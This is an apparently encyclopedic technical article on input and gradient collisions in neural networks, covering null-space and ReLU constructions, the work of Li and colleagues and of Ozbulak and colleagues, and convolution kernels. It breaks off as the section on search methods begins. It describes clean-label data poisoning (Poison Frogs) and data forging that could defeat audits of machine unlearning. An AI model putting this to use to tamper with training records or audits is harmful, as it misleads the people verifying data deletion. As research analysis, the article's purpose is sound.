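# Input collisions and gradient collisions in neural networks

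## What counts as a collision

A collision is a pair of different things that a neural network, or the procedure that trains it, turns into the same result. An *input collision* is a pair of different inputs, such as two images, that a trained network fails to tell apart because it computes the same internal numbers or the same final scores for both. A *gradient collision* is a pair of different batches of training data that change a network's weights in the same way during one step of training. Gradient collisions bear on whether two sets of training data can produce the same weights. If they can, the weights alone are not enough to determine which set a developer used.

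Li, Zhang and Malik (2019), in *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*, came to input collisions from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly so that a network classifies them differently. They looked instead for large alterations that change almost nothing inside the network. Gradient collisions came up in work on privacy law. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, asked how a developer could prove that a model no longer carries traces of a person's data, and ran into the problem that different batches can give arbitrarily similar updates.

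### Layers, logits and one training step

Most networks are chains of layers. A typical layer receives a vector $x$, multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a vector of biases $c$, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every component. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero:

$$z = Wx + c, \qquad h = \max(z, 0).$$

The entries of $z$ are the layer's pre-activations, and the entries of $h$ are its activations. The next layer takes $h$ as input. The last layer of a classifier usually has no ReLU and outputs one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit.

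Training means choosing the weights and biases. Write $\theta$ for all of them together and $f_\theta$ for the network. In supervised learning the developer has a set of examples $(x, y)$, each an input with its correct label, and a loss function $\ell$ that measures how far the network's output is from the label. A minibatch $B$ is a small set of $b$ examples, and its loss is the average over them. The gradient of that loss is a vector with one entry for each weight, and the entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as the weight rises. One step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

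$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(B_t;\theta_t), \qquad \mathcal{L}(B;\theta) = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{(x,y)\in B} \ell(f_\theta(x), y).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small positive number that the developer sets. Training repeats the step many times with new minibatches. The examples affect the new weights only through their averaged gradient, so the step loses any information about the batch that the average does not preserve.

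### Two maps with the weights held fixed

For a fixed $\theta$ there are two functions to look at, one on inputs and one on minibatches:

$$A^{(k)}_\theta : x \mapsto \text{activations at layer } k, \qquad\qquad G_\theta : B \mapsto \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(B;\theta).$$

An input collision at layer $k$ is a pair $x \neq x'$ with $A^{(k)}_\theta(x) = A^{(k)}_\theta(x')$. *Exact feature collisions in neural networks* (Ozbulak, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition in different notation. A gradient collision is a pair of distinct minibatches with $G_\theta(B) = G_\theta(B')$. The SGD step depends only on the current weights, the learning rate and the gradient, so both minibatches lead to the same next weights. A function is injective if it never maps two different arguments to the same value, so a collision is a failure of injectivity.

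Whether two inputs collide can depend on the layer at which they are compared. If they have the same activations at layer $k$, they also have the same activations at every later layer and the same logits, because the later layers receive no other input. But two inputs can have the same logits even if their activations differ at every earlier layer.

For minibatches, "distinct" needs a definition. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, compare minibatches of equal size and require that at least one example in $B$ does not occur in $B'$, so shuffling the same examples does not count. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a proposal for verifiable deletion of training data, drops the size condition because what matters there is whether any batch without the deleted records can replace one that contains them. Under either definition, a gradient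 collision is specific to one $\theta$, and after another training step the same two minibatches will generally no longer have equal gradients.

A network with two weights is enough to show both kinds of collision. Let $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with $w = (1,1)$, and let the loss be $\tfrac12(f(x)-y)^2$, so that the gradient for a single example is $(f(x)-y)\,x$. The inputs $(1,3)$ and $(2,2)$ both give the output 4, which makes them an input collision. If both carry the label 2, their gradients are $2\cdot(1,3) = (2,6)$ and $2\cdot(2,2) = (4,4)$, and a training step does tell them apart. Now take $(1,3)$ with label 2 and $(2,6)$ with label 7. The outputs are 4 and 8 and the errors are 2 and 1, yet both gradients are $(2,6)$. This pair is a gradient collision between inputs that the network separates easily. (It depends on the missing bias. The gradient for a bias would be the error itself,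 which differs between the two examples.)

### What the attacker may choose

Li and colleagues took the word "collision" from hashing. A cryptographic hash function compresses a message to a short string of fixed length, and its users rely on nobody being able to find two messages with the same string. Rogaway and Shrimpton (2004), in *Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics*, distinguish three tasks that an attacker might face, and the tasks differ in how much the attacker gets to choose. All three carry over to networks if the attacker knows the weights:

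| Task | The attacker receives | Goal with inputs | Goal with minibatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preimage | a result | any input with those activations | any minibatch with that gradient |
| Second preimage | an input or a minibatch | a different input with the same activations | a different minibatch with the same gradient |
| Collision | no target | any two inputs with the same activations | any two minibatches with the same gradient |

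Finding a collision is easier than finding a second preimage because the attacker chooses both inputs. An attacker who can find second preimages can produce a collision by starting from any input, but one who has found a collision may not know how to find a partner for an input that someone else picked. (Rogaway and Shrimpton confirm this ordering for two of their three formal versions of the second-preimage problem and show that it fails for the third.) The gap can be very large. *Hash Functions*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, lists the function SHA3-256 as having 128 bits of strength against collisions and 256 bits against second preimages, or roughly $2^{128}$ operations against $2^{256}$. The number of bits is halved for collisions because $N$ random messages make about $N^2/2$ pairs, and a match in any pair is a collision.

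Much of the work on "collisions" in networks is about second preimages. Li and colleagues start from a given target image. Forging starts from a given minibatch, which a developer replaces in a training record with another that gives nearly the same update. Gradient inversion, where an attacker sees a gradient and tries to recover the minibatch that produced it, is closely related to the preimage task. Gradient collisions limit inversion because no method can determine from the gradient alone which of two colliding minibatches produced it.

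In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Baluta uses "collision-resistant" in a different sense from hashing. A hash function always has collisions, and it is collision-resistant if nobody can find them. Baluta calls a training step collision-resistant if no two training samples give the same update at that point in training, which means the map from samples to updates is injective on the set of training samples.

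### Exact, approximate, and merely the same class

*zkUnlearner* distinguishes exact matches, where the distance between two gradients is zero, from approximate ones, where it is below a small positive number $\epsilon$. The same distinction applies to activations. An exact input collision stays exact in all later layers, but in an approximate one, later layers can increase or decrease the difference between the activations.

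A tolerance means little until one knows what it applies to. Suliman and colleagues measure the distance between the weights after the step, and by the step formula this is the distance between the gradients times the learning rate:

$$\|\theta_{t+1} - \theta'_{t+1}\| = \eta\,\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(B;\theta_t) - \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(B';\theta_t)\|.$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, a gap of $10^{-4}$ between gradients becomes a gap of $10^{-6}$ between weights.

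Rounding also affects whether two computed gradients are exactly equal. Because computers round, $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$, and a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Two correct computations of the same training step can therefore differ in the last digits. Suliman and colleagues call this difference the reproduction error. The gradients of two minibatches may be mathematically equal and still differ by about that much when computed.

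Sharing a predicted class is a much weaker condition than sharing logits. The logits $(5,1,0)$ and $(2,1,0)$ both rank the first class highest, but softmax gives that class a probability of about 98% for the first and 67% for the second. A classifier with ten classes must assign at least two of any eleven images to the same class, but that alone does not make them a collision. Even equal probabilities do not guarantee equal logits, since softmax ignores a constant added to all of them. For example, $(5,1,0)$ and $(6,2,1)$ give identical probabilities.

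Readers of the literature will also meet the term "feature collision", which has two meanings. For Li and colleagues it requires only that an input share its activations with a target, or nearly so. The input itself may look like anything. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, add a second requirement. They wanted to slip a doctored image into a training set so that the retrained network would misclassify one chosen target, and the doctored image had to look harmless to the person labelling it. So they searched for

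$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(x_{\text{target}})\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - x_{\text{base}}\|^2,$$

where $f$ gives the activations of the next-to-last layer, $x_{\text{base}}$ is an ordinary image from another class, and $\beta$ sets how closely the result must resemble it. A dog picture with the activations of a particular fish picture would qualify. A field of noise with the same activations would be a feature collision for Li and colleagues and useless to Shafahi and colleagues. The match was approximate here too. In one experiment the search stopped once the two activation vectors were less than 3 units apart, a threshold that Shafahi and colleagues took from the smallest distance between any two training points.

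### Why collisions must exist, and why that does not find them

By the pigeonhole principle, if a function has more possible inputs than possible outputs, two inputs must share an output. Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets*, apply this to a layer that takes $n$ numbers and returns $m$ numbers, all of them $+1$ or $-1$. There are $2^n$ possible inputs and $2^m$ possible outputs, so collisions are certain whenever $m < n$.

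The principle also applies to ordinary image classifiers, because there are finitely many digital images. Each handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, which allows $2^{6272}$ images. Ten 32-bit logits can take at most $2^{320}$ values, so on average at least $2^{5952}$ possible images share each vector of logits, whatever the weights are. However, nearly all of those images are noise, and the count doesn't guarantee that any two recognisable digits collide.

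For gradients, counting often can't prove that collisions exist, because a gradient has one entry for each of the model's parameters. It can for a small MNIST classifier with a single layer of 7,850 weights and biases. At 32 bits per entry, the gradient has at most $2^{251{,}200}$ values, and there are more than $2^{257{,}000}$ possible minibatches of 41 labelled images, so at least two minibatches must give exactly the same stored gradient. With a million weights and minibatches of 100 images, the gradient has 32 million bits and the minibatch fewer than 630,000, so collisions may still exist, but counting doesn't prove it.

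Real-valued inputs need a different argument, because a line has as many points as a plane. Interleaving the digits of two real numbers even packs them into one without loss, but this packing is discontinuous, and the usual network layers are continuous. Ozbulak and colleagues use Brouwer's invariance of domain theorem, which implies that no continuous injective map exists from a space of $q$ dimensions to one of $M < q$ dimensions. If such a map existed, appending $q - M$ zeros to each output would give a continuous injective map from $q$-dimensional space into itself. By Brouwer's theorem, its image would contain a small ball around each of its points. But the image lies in the slice where the last $q - M$ coordinates are zero, which contains no such ball.

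A network that maps 784 pixels to ten logits therefore has input collisions whatever its weights. Collisions are also guaranteed in some networks whose output is as large as their input. Ozbulak and colleagues mention autoencoders, which reproduce their input and often pass it through a narrow layer in the middle. The theorem applies at the narrow layer, and inputs that collide there also produce the same output. The theorem does not guarantee that the colliding inputs have whole-number pixel values, so the pair may not correspond to any two image files.

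Neither argument shows how to find a collision. Rogaway and Shrimpton point out that for any fixed hash function with more inputs than outputs, an efficient program that outputs a collision exists, since it only has to print a pair already written into it, but people may have no way to find that program. Suliman and colleagues dismiss exhaustive search as intractable because MNIST's format allows about $10^{1889}$ labelled images, even before they are combined into minibatches. The difficulty of the search depends heavily on which inputs are allowed. Finding a collision can be a serious computational problem when the inputs are limited to $+1$ and $-1$. If inputs can be any real numbers, elementary linear algebra is enough to find collisions in a layer with fewer outputs than inputs, so Benedetti and colleagues exclude real-valued inputs from their study.

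## Exact collisions from weight matrices and ReLU units

The linear algebra fits on one line. Let $W$ be a layer's weight matrix and $c$ its biases, and suppose some nonzero vector $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$. Then for every number $t$

$$W(x + tv) + c = Wx + t\,Wv + c = Wx + c.$$

If $Wv = 0$, the inputs $x$ and $x + tv$ have the same pre-activations, so they collide at this layer and every later one, whatever the biases, activation function and later weights are. The vectors $v$ that satisfy this condition make up the kernel, or null space, of $W$. If $W$ belongs to the first layer, $x$ is the raw input, and adding a kernel vector to it directly gives a colliding input.

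Take a layer with three inputs, two outputs and the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A kernel vector must satisfy $v_1 + v_3 = 0$ and $v_2 + v_3 = 0$, so the kernel consists of the multiples of $(1,1,-1)$. Adding $2(1,1,-1)$ to $(1,2,0)$ gives $(3,4,-2)$. The matrix sends $(1,2,0)$ to $(1+0,\ 2+0) = (1,2)$ and $(3,4,-2)$ to $(3-2,\ 4-2) = (1,2)$. The inputs that map to $(1,2)$ are exactly those on the line $(1+t,\ 2+t,\ -t)$.

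The kernel's dimension is the number of inputs minus the rank of $W$ (the number of linearly independent rows), by the rank-nullity theorem. A layer with $d$ inputs and $N < d$ outputs has rank at most $N$, so its kernel has at least $d - N$ dimensions. If $N \geq d$, the kernel contains nonzero vectors exactly when the rank is less than $d$, which the shape of the matrix does not guarantee.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*, call kernel vectors harmless perturbations and split any input change $\delta$ into a part inside the kernel and a part perpendicular to it. Only the perpendicular part affects the layer's output. In the example, the change $(1,0,0)$ splits into $\tfrac13(1,1,-1)$ and $\tfrac13(2,-1,1)$. Applying $W$ to the second part gives $(1,0)$, the same as applying it to the whole change. The size of a change is therefore a poor predictor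 of its effect. Adding a kernel vector of any length to an adversarial example gives another with exactly the same logits.

### What ReLU adds

Li and colleagues found a second source of exact collisions in the activation function. Fix a target input $x^t$ and write $z^t = Wx^t + c$ for its pre-activations. Call unit $i$ active if $z^t_i > 0$ and inactive otherwise. Since ReLU erases only the differences between numbers that are zero or below, another input $x$ has the same activations as the target exactly when

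$$w_i \cdot x + c_i = z^t_i \ \text{ for each active unit}, \qquad w_i \cdot x + c_i \le 0 \ \text{ for each inactive unit},$$

where $w_i$ is the $i$-th row of $W$. An inactive unit may become as negative as it likes. Geometrically, each equality is a hyperplane and each inequality is a half-space (everything on one side of a hyperplane). Their intersection is a convex polytope, possibly an unbounded one. Convex means that if two inputs belong to the set, so does every point on the straight line between them.

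With biases $(0,-3)$, the example layer gives the input $(1,2,0)$ pre-activations $(1,-1)$ and activations $(1,0)$. The colliding inputs are those with $x_1 + x_3 = 1$ and $x_2 + x_3 \le 3$. They form a half-plane, whereas the kernel alone gave a line. For example, the input $(1,-5,0)$ has pre-activations $(1,-8)$, so it collides with the target. It differs from the target by $(0,-7,0)$, which is not a kernel vector, so this collision comes from ReLU. ReLU can also produce collisions when the kernel contains only zero. If a layer's two pre-activations equal its two inputs, the target $(1,-1)$ collides with $(1,t)$ for every $t \le 0$.

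Proposition 1 in the paper states the general case. Let $N_+$ be the number of active units and $d$ the number of inputs to the layer, and assume $N_+ < d$. Let $W_+$ contain the rows of the active units and $W_-$ the remaining rows. Each equality removes at most one dimension, so the equalities leave a flat subspace of at least $d - N_+$ dimensions. If $\ker(W_+)$ is not contained in $\ker(W_-)$, at least one inequality cuts this subspace, and the colliding inputs form a convex polytope inside it. If $\ker(W_+)$ is contained in $\ker(W_-)$, moving within the subspace changes no pre-activation, so every point in it collides with the target.

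The condition depends only on the number of active units, so a layer with 500 inputs and 1,000 units meets it for any target that activates fewer than 500 units. If the active rows have rank $d$, the equalities have only one solution, and no other input collides with the target at that layer.

The polytope always contains the target, which meets all the conditions itself, so it can't be empty, as one of the NeurIPS reviewers of Li and colleagues worried it could be. But it can shrink to a single point. Suppose a layer has one input $x$ and two units that compute $x$ and $-x$. At the target $x = 0$ neither unit is active, so $N_+ = 0 < 1$ and the proposition applies, yet the inequalities $x \le 0$ and $-x \le 0$ allow only $x = 0$. The polytope can shrink like this only if an inactive unit has a pre-activation of exactly zero. If every inactive unit is strictly below zero, they all stay below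 zero after a small enough step within the subspace, so the polytope has the full dimension of the subspace.

Pooling also produces collisions. Max pooling keeps only the largest number in each small region, so the other numbers can change without affecting the output as long as they stay below the maximum. Average pooling is linear and has a kernel. Sigmoid, tanh and leaky ReLU are injective, and Chen and colleagues show that such functions add no collisions to those of the weight matrix. But sigmoid and tanh flatten out for large inputs, and Li and colleagues point out that large changes in the flat region have almost no effect on the output, which creates approximate collisions.

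Li and colleagues conclude that more training data can change the volume of the polytopes but cannot remove them, because they come from the architecture. This is right for a layer with fewer units than inputs. But in a wider layer, $N_+$ depends on the weights, and training can change the weights so that more units are active.

### The search of 2019

To find colliding images, Li and colleagues chose one inactive unit $i$ of the target and looked for an image $u$ that minimises

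$$\frac{\alpha}{2} \sum_{j \text{ active}} \big(z_j(u) - z^t_j\big)^2 \;+\; \beta\Big( z_i(u) + \sum_{\substack{j \text{ inactive} \\ j \neq i}} |z_j(u)| \Big).$$

Here $z_j(u)$ is the pre-activation of unit $j$ for the image $u$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The first sum keeps the active units close to their target values. The other terms push unit $i$ as far below zero as possible and hold the remaining inactive units near zero. Each choice of $i$ was meant to lead to a different corner of the polytope. Weighted averages of the corners then give any number of further colliding images.

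Li and colleagues tried this on an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 256 units and a test accuracy of 96.64%. They looked for collisions with a handwritten 7 at the first hidden layer. One search started from the target and another from a different image in the dataset, and each produced five images. They then drew 2,000 random weighted averages from each set of five, and the network classified all of them as a 7 with probability 1.0. The images in the first set still looked like sevens, though less clear ones, while those in the second set were plainly not sevens.

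The ImageNet experiments used fc6, the first fully connected layer of the convolutional network VGG-16. The network again assigned all 2,000 samples from each polytope to the target's class, with average probabilities between 0.963 and 0.996.

The images within a set looked much alike to people, who are bad at seeing fine-grained differences. Li and colleagues therefore also tried a variant of the search that built images from pieces of real photographs. They collected about 37 million 32-by-32-pixel patches from a tenth of the ImageNet images, looked up the patches most similar to each part of a starting image, and searched only over blends of these. Starting from a photograph of a church, they found one set of images that matched the church itself and another that matched a cleaver.

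| Experiment | Target's probability | Samples' probability | Distance between found images | Distance between dataset images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, start from target | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.33 | 10.21 | 13.0% |
| MNIST, start from another image | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.28 | 10.21 | 12.5% |
| VGG-16, start from another image | 0.993 | 0.995 | 4,907 | 37,538 | 13.1% |
| VGG-16 patches, church to church | 0.952 | 0.877 | 8,597 | 37,538 | 22.9% |
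| VGG-16 patches, church to cleaver | 0.999 | 0.800 | 9,588 | 37,538 | 25.5% |

The distances are averages over pairs. Those between found images are from one colliding image to another, not to the target. In the other VGG-16 runs without patches, the ratio was as high as 24%.

The patch results show most clearly that these collisions are approximate. The samples averaged a probability of 0.800 for the cleaver class, whereas an exact collision with the cleaver would have given 0.999. The proposition also does not predict that averages of colliding images collide in VGG-16, because the convex set it describes lies in the space of activations entering fc6, and the map from pixels to those activations is not linear. Every sample did keep the target's class, but this is an experimental finding about this network.

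The MNIST case has the opposite problem, because an exact solution was available without any search. With 784 pixels and only 256 units in the first layer, the kernel of the first matrix has at least 528 dimensions. Adding any kernel vector to the handwritten 7 gives an exact collision. If pixels may take any value, the polytope therefore contains whole straight lines and has no corners. A second reviewer of Li and colleagues had asked whether the minimiser is always a corner or only near one. For this network, the five images are just points in or near the colliding set, which is enough for taking averages.

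A third reviewer was not convinced that the images in a set look very different from one another, and saw traces of the target even in the patch versions. Li and colleagues address a similar concern in a footnote, arguing that however much the colliding images resemble one another, they clearly differ from the target, and the network treats them as nearly identical to it.

### The null-space search

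Ozbulak and colleagues dropped the optimisation and worked with the kernel itself. Their null-space search computes a basis of the kernel of the first weight matrix, picks a basis vector $\varphi$, and forms

$$\hat{x} = x + \beta\varphi,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the change. One computation of the kernel serves for every image, and the method works equally well for networks that outline or locate objects. Nothing in it depends on ReLU. Heat maps that show which parts of an image influenced the prediction also coincide for the two images, if one computes them at layers after the collision.

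The method requires a kernel with at least one dimension. Of the 19 vision networks that Ozbulak and colleagues examined, 15 have such a kernel at the first layer. Its dimension is 84 for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and 0 for VGG-16. It is 13 for ViT-Base and 576 for DeiT-Tiny, both vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence.

Most of these numbers follow from the shape of the matrix. DeiT-Tiny turns each patch of 16 by 16 pixels in three colours, or 768 numbers, into 192 numbers, which leaves a kernel of $768 - 192 = 576$ dimensions. VGG-16 computes 64 numbers from each window of 27, so the shape does not force a kernel. ViT-Base has a square matrix, with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, so the 13 dimensions of its kernel must come from a loss of rank. Software computes rank by counting the singular values (the factors by which a matrix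 stretches its main directions) above some small cutoff. The matrix may therefore shrink these 13 directions almost to zero, in which case the collisions would be very close but not exact.

In their supplement, Ozbulak and colleagues give a general reason to expect such directions. They argue that the smallest eigenvalue of $WW^\top$ tends to zero as a random matrix grows, so larger networks are more likely to have near-collisions. The theorem behind this argument is for square matrices. They say the argument extends to other shapes, but for a random matrix with twice as many outputs as inputs, the smallest eigenvalue grows with size, so the conclusion doesn't apply to layers that widen their input.

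Exact collisions cause trouble for tools that use a network to compare images. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) measures how different two images are by comparing their activations in a trained network. Ozbulak and colleagues computed it for 100 images and their colliding partners, and it stayed at 0, the score for identical images, however large they made $\beta$. PSNR, an older measure that compares pixels directly, did reflect the change.

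The LPIPS score of zero depends on which network LPIPS uses. Chen and colleagues also measured LPIPS for kernel perturbations on small colour images from the CIFAR-10 dataset and got 0.2031. This is probably because they took the kernel from a ResNet-50 and LPIPS normally runs on another network. Kernel vectors seldom carry over from one network to another. In their supplement, Ozbulak and colleagues report finding no basis vector that two ResNet models share. Chen and colleagues use this to identify models, since a large kernel perturbation from one model leaves that model's outputs unchanged but changes the outputs of another.

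Rounding makes the equality slightly inexact in practice. Ozbulak and colleagues plotted the largest outputs of ResNet-50's first convolution and later blocks for inputs made from each of the 84 basis vectors, all of which were below $1.5 \times 10^{-14}$. In their earlier 2022 preprint, they give a first-layer error of about $10^{-15}$ in double precision and $10^{-7}$ in single precision, and warn that later layers may enlarge it.

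The same algebra applies to later layers but yields less there. If $\varphi$ lies in the kernel of layer $k$, then adding it to the activations that enter this layer changes nothing afterwards. To get an input collision one still needs an image $x'$ that produces those altered activations, which means solving

$$f^{(k-1)}(x') = f^{(k-1)}(x) + \varphi,$$

where $f^{(k-1)}$ is the part of the network before layer $k$. Ozbulak and colleagues note that a solution exists, after rescaling $\varphi$, if $f^{(k-1)}(x)$ lies in the interior of the set of activations that the network can produce. After a ReLU this rarely holds. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so any activation vector with a zero in it is on the boundary.

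Changing a hidden layer's values can be useful even without looking for an image that produces them. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a study of how to monitor AI systems that read chest X-rays, does this at the last layer, where a rank-5 matrix with a 1,019-dimensional kernel turns 1,024 numbers into five logits. The study shifts the 1,024 numbers along a kernel direction to create a change in the data that a monitor could detect but that cannot affect any diagnosis. It does not claim that any X-ray would produce the shifted numbers.

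### Overlapping windows

A convolutional layer applies one set of filters at many positions of an image. ResNet-50's first layer has 64 filters, which read windows of 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, or 147 numbers, at steps of two pixels. The matrix for a single window thus has 147 inputs and 64 outputs, so its kernel has at least 147 − 64 = 83 dimensions. The reported 84 is the dimension of this kernel. Versions of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples still have kernels of 83 dimensions in the supplement by Ozbulak and colleagues, because no training method can go lower with these shapes.

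A change to the image leaves the layer's whole output unchanged only if it lies in the kernel at every window position. In the vision transformers the windows are patches that don't overlap, so one can choose a kernel vector for each patch separately. Ozbulak and colleagues did this with ViT-Base and could distort part of a picture while leaving the rest intact. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patches, so its kernel has $196 \times 13 = 2{,}548$ dimensions for ViT-Base and $196 \times 576 = 112{,}896$ for DeiT-Tiny, which is three quarters of the image's dimensions.

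With overlapping windows the choices interfere. Use the two rows of the example matrix, $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$, as filters on a row of four pixels, and move the window by one pixel. The window kernel consists of the multiples of $(1,1,-1)$. A change $(\delta_1,\delta_2,\delta_3,\delta_4)$ that has no effect must satisfy

$$(\delta_1,\delta_2,\delta_3) = a\,(1,1,-1), \qquad (\delta_2,\delta_3,\delta_4) = b\,(1,1,-1).$$

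The two windows share $\delta_2$ and $\delta_3$. The shared entries require $a = b$ and $-a = b$, so $a$ and $b$ are both zero, and no nonzero change gives zero at both windows. For example, repeating the kernel vector along the row gives the change $(1,1,-1,1)$. The output is zero at the first window, but the second window contains $(1,-1,1)$ and outputs $(2,0)$. On six pixels with a step of three, the windows would not overlap, and $(a,a,-a,b,b,-b)$ would give zero at both for any $a$ and $b$.

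The table compares the kernel for one window with the size of the whole first layer. Only the kernel dimensions come from Ozbulak and colleagues. The other numbers are calculated from the standard designs for 224 by 224 pixel images, which have 150,528 input values.

| Network | Numbers per window | Filters | Kernel per window | Windows overlap | Outputs of the first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
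| DeiT-Tiny | 768 | 192 | 576 | no | 37,632 |
| ViT-Base | 768 | 768 | 13 | no | 150,528 |
| AlexNet | 363 | 64 | 299 | yes | 193,600 |
| ResNet-50 | 147 | 64 | 84 | yes | 802,816 |
| VGG-16 | 27 | 64 | 0 | yes | 3,211,264 |

ResNet-50's first layer has over five times as many outputs as inputs, so the dimension count gives no reason to expect a nontrivial null space for the whole image. A nontrivial null space for each window does not guarantee one for the image.

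Ozbulak and colleagues extend their result to convolutions by writing the layer as $VW$, where $V$ is a table with one row for each window position. If $W$ maps a vector to zero, adding that vector to every row of $V$ leaves $VW$ unchanged. But most pixels occur in several windows, so a change to $V$ corresponds to a change to the image only if all copies of each pixel change by the same amount. For ResNet-50, $V$ has 12,544 rows of 147 numbers, about twelve times as many numbers as the image. Ozbulak and colleagues say in the 2022 preprint that, for a convolution, "input size" means the size of this expanded table, but they don't repeat this in the 2026 article.

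The supplement by Ozbulak and colleagues mentions that ResNets move the window two pixels at a time and add a three-pixel border around the image, but not that the windows overlap. It describes making kernel vectors into images "by repetition" and adding these unchanged to photographs. If this means laying blocks of 7 by 7 pixels side by side, only the windows that line up with a block contain a kernel vector, which is 256 of the 12,544 windows. The others contain shifted versions of the block, which need not be in the kernel. One could instead look for an image in which every window contains the same kernel vector, but its pattern would have to repeat every two pixels, which leaves 12 free numbers to satisfy 64 equations.

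The plot with outputs below $1.5 \times 10^{-14}$ confirms that the basis vectors are accurate, but the claim that the distorted photographs collide exactly in ResNet-50 needs separate evidence. Shifted windows should give much larger outputs. A standard ResNet-50 also adds constants after each convolution, so its later activations would be far from zero even if the first layer returned only zeros. The plot probably shows something other than the complete network's output for a tiled image, such as the effect of the weights on the expanded table.

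Chen and colleagues instead write a whole convolutional layer as one large matrix from image to output, taking step and border into account, and compute the kernel of that matrix. They find that if the filters are linearly independent and at least as large as the step, the kernel's dimension is the number of inputs minus the number of outputs, or zero if that difference is negative. In tests on CIFAR-10, they varied the output size of the first convolution in several networks by changing its step. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 numbers, and with a step of two, 12 filters already produce 3,072 outputs, so the formula gives a kernel of dimension zero.

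Where a kernel existed, the outputs matched as closely as computer arithmetic allows. A ResNet-50's outputs for original and changed images differed by $3.6 \times 10^{-15}$ on average, and by $8.6 \times 10^{-15}$ when Chen and colleagues made the change 32 times larger. For layers without a kernel, they computed the change of a given length that affects the layer least, which is the eigenvector of $A^\top A$ with the smallest eigenvalue, where $A$ is the large matrix. This change gave an error of 0.0003 at the smallest size and 0.0105 at the largest, compared with 0.12 and 5.0 for Gaussian noise at the same settings. So a network without exact first-layer collisions can still have quite good approximate ones.

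The formula needs one more condition. For fully connected layers, the 2024 preprint of *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* states that the kernel contains only zero if the matrix's columns are linearly independent, and not otherwise. Independent filters do not ensure this in a convolution. For example, applying the filters $(1,-1,0)$ and $(0,1,-1)$ to a row of four pixels with a step of one gives four outputs. The filters are independent, yet raising all four pixels by the same amount leaves the outputs unchanged. Comparing the numbers of inputs and outputs therefore does not prove that ResNet-50's first layer is free of collisions. A proof would need the rank of the full matrix, which has 802,816 rows.

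ResNet-50 is still not injective. Its last convolutional block outputs 100,352 numbers, fewer than the image has, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees collisions by that point. But because of the overlap, the simple recipe for constructing them no longer works.

### Valid pixels and natural images

Adding a kernel vector to an image can push pixels out of range. In the example, $(3,4,-2)$ is not a valid image because pixel brightness can't be negative. The input $(1,2,0)$ does collide with valid images, such as $(0,1,1)$, which also gives $(1,2)$. The all-black input $(0,0,0)$ collides with none, because every nonzero multiple of $(1,1,-1)$ has a negative entry. If all pixels lie strictly between the limits, adding a small enough multiple of any kernel vector keeps them there. Pixels that are fully black or fully white can move in only one direction, and an MNIST digit consists mostly of such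 pixels.

Ozbulak and colleagues show distortions with $\beta$ doubling from 8 up to 8,192 according to the supplement's text, or 2,048 according to a caption. They don't explain how these values relate to the pixel range. If the basis vectors have length one, as is usual, a typical entry for ResNet-50 is about $1/\sqrt{147} \approx 0.08$. At $\beta = 8{,}192$ a typical pixel would then change by about 676, while pixel values normally run from 0 to 255. If the pixels were clipped to that range, the resulting change would generally no longer be a kernel vector.

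Chen and colleagues search for the combination of kernel vectors that makes the new image as different as possible from the original, adding a penalty for each pixel below 0 or above 1. They wanted to protect privacy by letting a user send a server an image that people can't recognise and still get the right classification. Accuracy stayed exactly the same, while Gaussian noise that hid the images about as well lowered it by 32 percentage points. The penalty discourages invalid pixels but doesn't rule them out. The patch method of Li and colleagues does rule them out, because a weighted average of real pixels always lies between 0 and 1, but its collisions are only approximate.

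Saving the result as an ordinary image file rounds each pixel to a whole number. The rounding errors don't form a kernel vector, so an exact collision becomes approximate. If the first layer has fewer outputs than inputs, its kernel does contain nonzero vectors of whole numbers, because stored weights are rational numbers, but the entries of these vectors may be far larger than 255, the maximum pixel value.

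Ozbulak and colleagues leave the question of whether natural images collide exactly to future study. They expect that collisions can arise without being constructed, but say that the ones they built may not occur in normal data. Geometry suggests that exact first-layer collisions are rare. If the target activates at least one unit with nonzero weights, the inputs that collide with it in the first layer must satisfy at least one equality, so they form a set of lower dimension than the input space. An input drawn from any smooth probability distribution has zero probability of falling in that set. If the target activates no units, only inequalities remain, and a whole region of inputs can share the same activations. Real images are neither continuous nor random, and pictures that differ only in a few pixels are common, so the argument gives an expectation, not a measured rate. It also doesn't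 establish how often two natural images come close to colliding.

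## Finding very different inputs with nearly the same activations

The kernel and ReLU constructions work on one layer at a time and rarely reach beyond the first. For deeper layers, researchers usually search. They choose a target input $x$, a layer $k$ and a starting input, which may be another image or random noise. They then hold the weights fixed and change the input by gradient descent until its activations are close to the target's. A common measure of closeness is

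$$D_k(x') = \frac{\|A^{(k)}_\theta(x') - A^{(k)}_\theta(x)\|}{\|A^{(k)}_\theta(x)\|}.$$

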